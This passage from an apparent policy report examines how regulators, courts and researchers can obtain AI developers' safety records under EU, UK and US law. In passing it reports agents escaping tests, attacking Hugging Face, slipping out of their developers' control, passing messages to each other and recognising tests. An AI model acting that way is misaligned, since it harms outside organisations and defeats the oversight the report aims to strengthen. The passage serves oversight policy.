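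Vetted researchers can see material that is too sensitive to publish. For the investigation of Mythos 5, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted ones. METR's planned review would add an organisation that neither ran the test that went wrong nor built the model that misbehaved. However, METR already works closely with Anthropic, and few other organisations have comparable access. An independent scientific body could choose some of the reviewers and include academics who have no agreement with any developer.

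Institutes could also report to legislators in confidence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, already reads secret material about the intelligence agencies and publishes redacted reports. A committee with similar powers over UK AISI could learn how long the institute had with each model, which findings a developer declined to act on, and whether ministers had asked it to withhold anything. But members who learn something alarming in confidence can't use it to persuade the public, and they may lack the technical staff to question what the institute tells them. Each year, the committee should therefore publish at least the number of models tested, days of access and unresolved findings.

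### Freedom of information

Freedom of information law applies to both institutes, but it probably doesn't give outsiders the records they most want. UK AISI is part of DSIT, a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. The act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence, and the last of these would probably cover a developer's transcripts.

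The confidentiality exemption covers only information that DSIT obtained from someone else, so it is a weaker reason to withhold the institute's own record of how many days it had access to a model, or the terms of an agreement that both sides negotiated. DSIT could still argue that releasing either would damage a company's commercial interests, but it would have to weigh that damage against the public interest.

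The American Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The act exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which probably includes most of what a developer hands over. It doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so a requester might not be able to get an informal report from the White House, but could still ask the Commerce Department for its copy. Neither country's act lets anyone request records that only the developer holds. In both countries, a request for the length of a test or the clause on publication is much more likely to succeed than a request for everything about GPT-6 Astra.

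## Laws that require developers to give access

Freedom of information requests can reach only records a government already holds, so what researchers can get this way depends largely on what the law makes developers hand over. None of the AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois gives independent researchers the right to demand a developer's internal safety data. These laws mostly require developers to inform a regulator, publish summaries or submit to an outside evaluator. Investigators and courts can obtain more, usually after something has gone wrong.

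| Who receives the information | Main laws | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026; California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Documents and access to models in the EU; incident reports in all three |
| Evaluator or auditor | EU Code of Practice; Illinois' SB 315, with annual audits from 2028 | Access for testing or auditing |
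| Public | The same EU and state rules | Safety plans and summaries of results |
| Court or investigator | Consumer protection and other general laws | Whatever a subpoena or court order covers |
| Independent researcher | None for AI developers; the EU Digital Services Act for large online platforms | Platform data, after a regulator approves the project |

### What the European Commission can demand

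The EU's AI Act gives its widest powers of access to the European Commission. These powers cover general-purpose models, which underlie products such as chatbots and agents. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

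Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is obeying the law. This could include monitoring logs, incident files and training records, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them. A company that refuses, or sends incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

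If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. The office can also do this to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. A developer can normally see this when evaluators work on its laptops.

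This is deeper access to a model than any private evaluator is known to have. METR, for example, can't see details of Anthropic's model architecture. But the evaluation power concerns the model, and neither article mentions private interviews with staff. An official could therefore test a checkpoint with its safeguards off without hearing from an engineer who thinks its training went wrong.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have the most recent experience inside these companies. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify them, and the Commission should still appoint such evaluators, perhaps by sending them to companies they haven't worked with.

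The public may see little of what the Commission learns, because Article 78 of the Act requires officials and anyone working with them to protect trade secrets, including source code. For independent researchers, the arrangement therefore resembles a closed partnership, except that the developer can't refuse to take part.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in August, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents AI providers and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, monitoring after release and independent external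 evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information", but this probably didn't make answering optional. A company may ignore a simple request for some AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for providers of general-purpose models.

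The companies answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

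Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't fix that, so the Commission would learn more by also asking which activity the companies monitor, how long they keep the logs, and how many planted test cases their monitors catch.

The Act also may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. That reading is sensible for an attack on a real company, but it would exclude misconduct that stays inside the developer's own systems, where the earliest warnings are likely to appear.

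The Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, although the decision could slip to January 2027. Officially, it had so far "only sent requests for information", so its power to demand model weights and employee-level access remained untested.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

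Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, and Meta refused to. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the chapter requires developers to have these models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by their own staff.

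Developers must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives several examples of access, including activations, gradients, token probabilities, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after Anthropic had signed the Code.

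What counts as "adequate" access is open to negotiation. A developer could plausibly argue that a cyber evaluator needs the model without safeguards but not its gradients, while an evaluator studying deception could argue that they need the gradients but not the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to settle such arguments in advance.

A developer may do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model already shown to be acceptably safe. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. In the second situation, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

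The exemption for similar models saves effort on minor updates, but developers make the comparison themselves. A new model that is better at recognising tests could look as safe as the old one when it is not. The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator is easier to abuse, because a developer could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody. The AI Office should ask any developer that uses this exemption what terms it offered and why evaluators said they declined.

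In June 2026, almost a year after the Code appeared, it was also still unclear who counts as independent. The AI Office was asking experts what qualifications and independence it should expect, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). A clear standard would settle, for example, whether Faculty qualifies even though its owner sells services built on Claude.

Under the Code, companies must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. The summaries describe the risk assessments and safeguards in general terms but don't include the evaluators' evidence. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU itself to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, which would require more technical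 staff as well as legal powers.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must say what kind of information they removed and why.

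California's Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few laws that covers models a company never releases. But California exempts these submissions from its public records law, so researchers can't use that law to obtain them.

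The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. A duty to report near misses would avoid this dispute.

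New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A company could report within three days that its AI agents attacked another organisation, but it would hardly have time to explain why, so the office will need follow-up reports.

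Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Their value will depend on whether the auditors can inspect logs as well as policies. A published summary would be hard to interpret unless it listed the records the auditors couldn't see. Because developers release models every few months, an annual audit may describe models they have already replaced.

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would gain some protection if sued over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors from 2027, with a way to report misconduct. Legislators later amended both bills. Neither original version gave outside researchers a right to see a developer's files, although a register could help readers distinguish qualified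 auditors from consultants who favor the developer.

SB 813's approach would give developers even more reason to choose a lenient evaluator, because certification would protect them in court and certifiers would compete for their business. The state would have to check the certifiers' work, which would require access to some of the same evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of this. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Its requirements, which would depend on the developer's size, include documents describing each model, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

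According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development. Licensing would keep out incompetent assessors, but a company could still choose a lenient one unless the under secretary assigned assessors to companies.

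In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said his AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new version might look quite different.

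The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single set of rules would spare companies from reporting the same incident three times. But if the Illinois law were overridden by Congress before 2028, the first audits it requires might never take place, and researchers would lose a chance to learn what mandatory audits uncover.

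### Whistleblowers, investigations and lawsuits

Employees can disclose information that a company left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for disclosing a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and promises confidentiality, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

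California's whistleblower protection does not list independent evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it would be of limited help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals. An employee could go to the attorney general instead, but METR is more likely to understand a strange training record and know what to ask next. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who tell evaluators working under an agreement with the company, since those evaluators must already keep secrets.

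The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony without waiting for an employee to come forward. It can question several developers at once, so it can compare them. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC generally keeps what it receives confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing until it publishes a report, brings a case or announces a settlement.

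State attorneys general have also acted. After the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency and telling it to preserve records on unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, according to Forkast. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. An order to preserve records is useful because a company might otherwise routinely delete old checkpoints and logs, leaving nobody able to reconstruct what had happened.

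California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked Anthropic for a similar count and not received it. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counted as losing control, and how thoroughly it looked for such cases. The cases are self-reported, and most were not separately confirmed attacks on outsiders.

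The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given the models and the testing environment. To judge that claim, the court would need to know what OpenAI's staff had seen before July, including the warning signs that nobody escalated in late May.

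OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose far more than a voluntary review would. Each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and neither OpenAI's publication terms nor its list of approved employees would limit the state's lawyers. But a judge can keep trade secrets sealed, and many cases settle before trial. Litigation also deals with past conduct and can take years, by which time the models in dispute will be obsolete.

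The financial penalties may not worry OpenAI much. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, though a court might count many more. The state's other demands, for changes in how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, could cost much more.

Suits like this also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI counted its incidents and reported them, and the number then appeared in a complaint against it. Mandatory reporting only partly solves this, because a company can report only what it has found. Regulators would also need to require companies to search for incidents and check how well they searched.

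### A right of access for researchers

The AI Act comes closest to helping independent scientists through its scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. According to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025), the AI Office first decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. But the panel can use this procedure only for its official tasks. Members can't use it to obtain transcripts for their own studies, and researchers outside the panel can't use it at all.

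The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for social networks, online marketplaces and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 40 lets researchers obtain non-public data to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and whether the companies' countermeasures work. The full procedure has been available since 29 October 2025 and has five steps:

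1. Researchers apply through an online portal and explain what data they need and why. The application goes to the national regulator where the platform has its European base, sometimes by way of the regulator in the researchers' own country.
2. The regulator vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
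3. If the regulator approves, normally within 80 working days, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to object. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. The platform provides the data in the way the regulator has set, for example in a secure computing environment.

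A version of this procedure would fix several problems with the current arrangements for AI. The regulator would choose the researchers, so a developer couldn't favour friendly ones. Critics who have no agreement with the developer could apply on the same terms as METR. The developer could object on trade secrecy grounds, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as totals instead of transcripts, and wouldn't have the final say. The duty to publish would stop a developer from suppressing an unwelcome result.

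Applying for data from AI developers would be harder than applying for data from platforms. Researchers know that a social network has posts, recommendations and moderation decisions, but someone outside an AI developer may not know that a certain monitor exists, or that agents have been leaving messages for each other. Developers would therefore need to publish an index of the kinds of safety records they hold, including the dates covered and any gaps.

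The procedure would also be too slow to inform decisions about whether to release a model. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and an objection could add about a month, whereas UK AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra less than 13 weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The procedure could work well for studies that don't depend on the latest model, such as whether cheating during training predicts later misconduct, or how often monitors miss it. A regulator could also approve researchers in advance so that they could start within days of a serious incident.

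The Digital Services Act mainly has to protect personal data and business secrets. AI developers also hold unpatched vulnerabilities, models that can attack other computers, and answers about making weapons. Vetting by a university ethics board wouldn't be enough for access to these. A law could restrict them to government institutes and specialists with security clearance, and still give other vetted researchers access to incident files, monitoring results and most transcripts of ordinary tests.

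Trade secrecy would cause the most disputes, especially over records of what a model was rewarded for in training. A company would probably object to nearly every request for these records, and the regulator would need technical staff who could tell whether the company's proposed alternative answered the researcher's question. Applying the existing law to chatbots wouldn't avoid these disputes. The Commission could treat a chatbot with enough users as a very large search engine, but Article 40 would then cover the risks of that public service and would hardly apply to a model that only the company's employees use.

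Some of the most useful data could be published rather than shared only with vetted researchers. A regulator could order every large developer to publish, each quarter, how many times its models left their containers, how many runs it searched for such incidents, and what share of planted cases its monitors caught.
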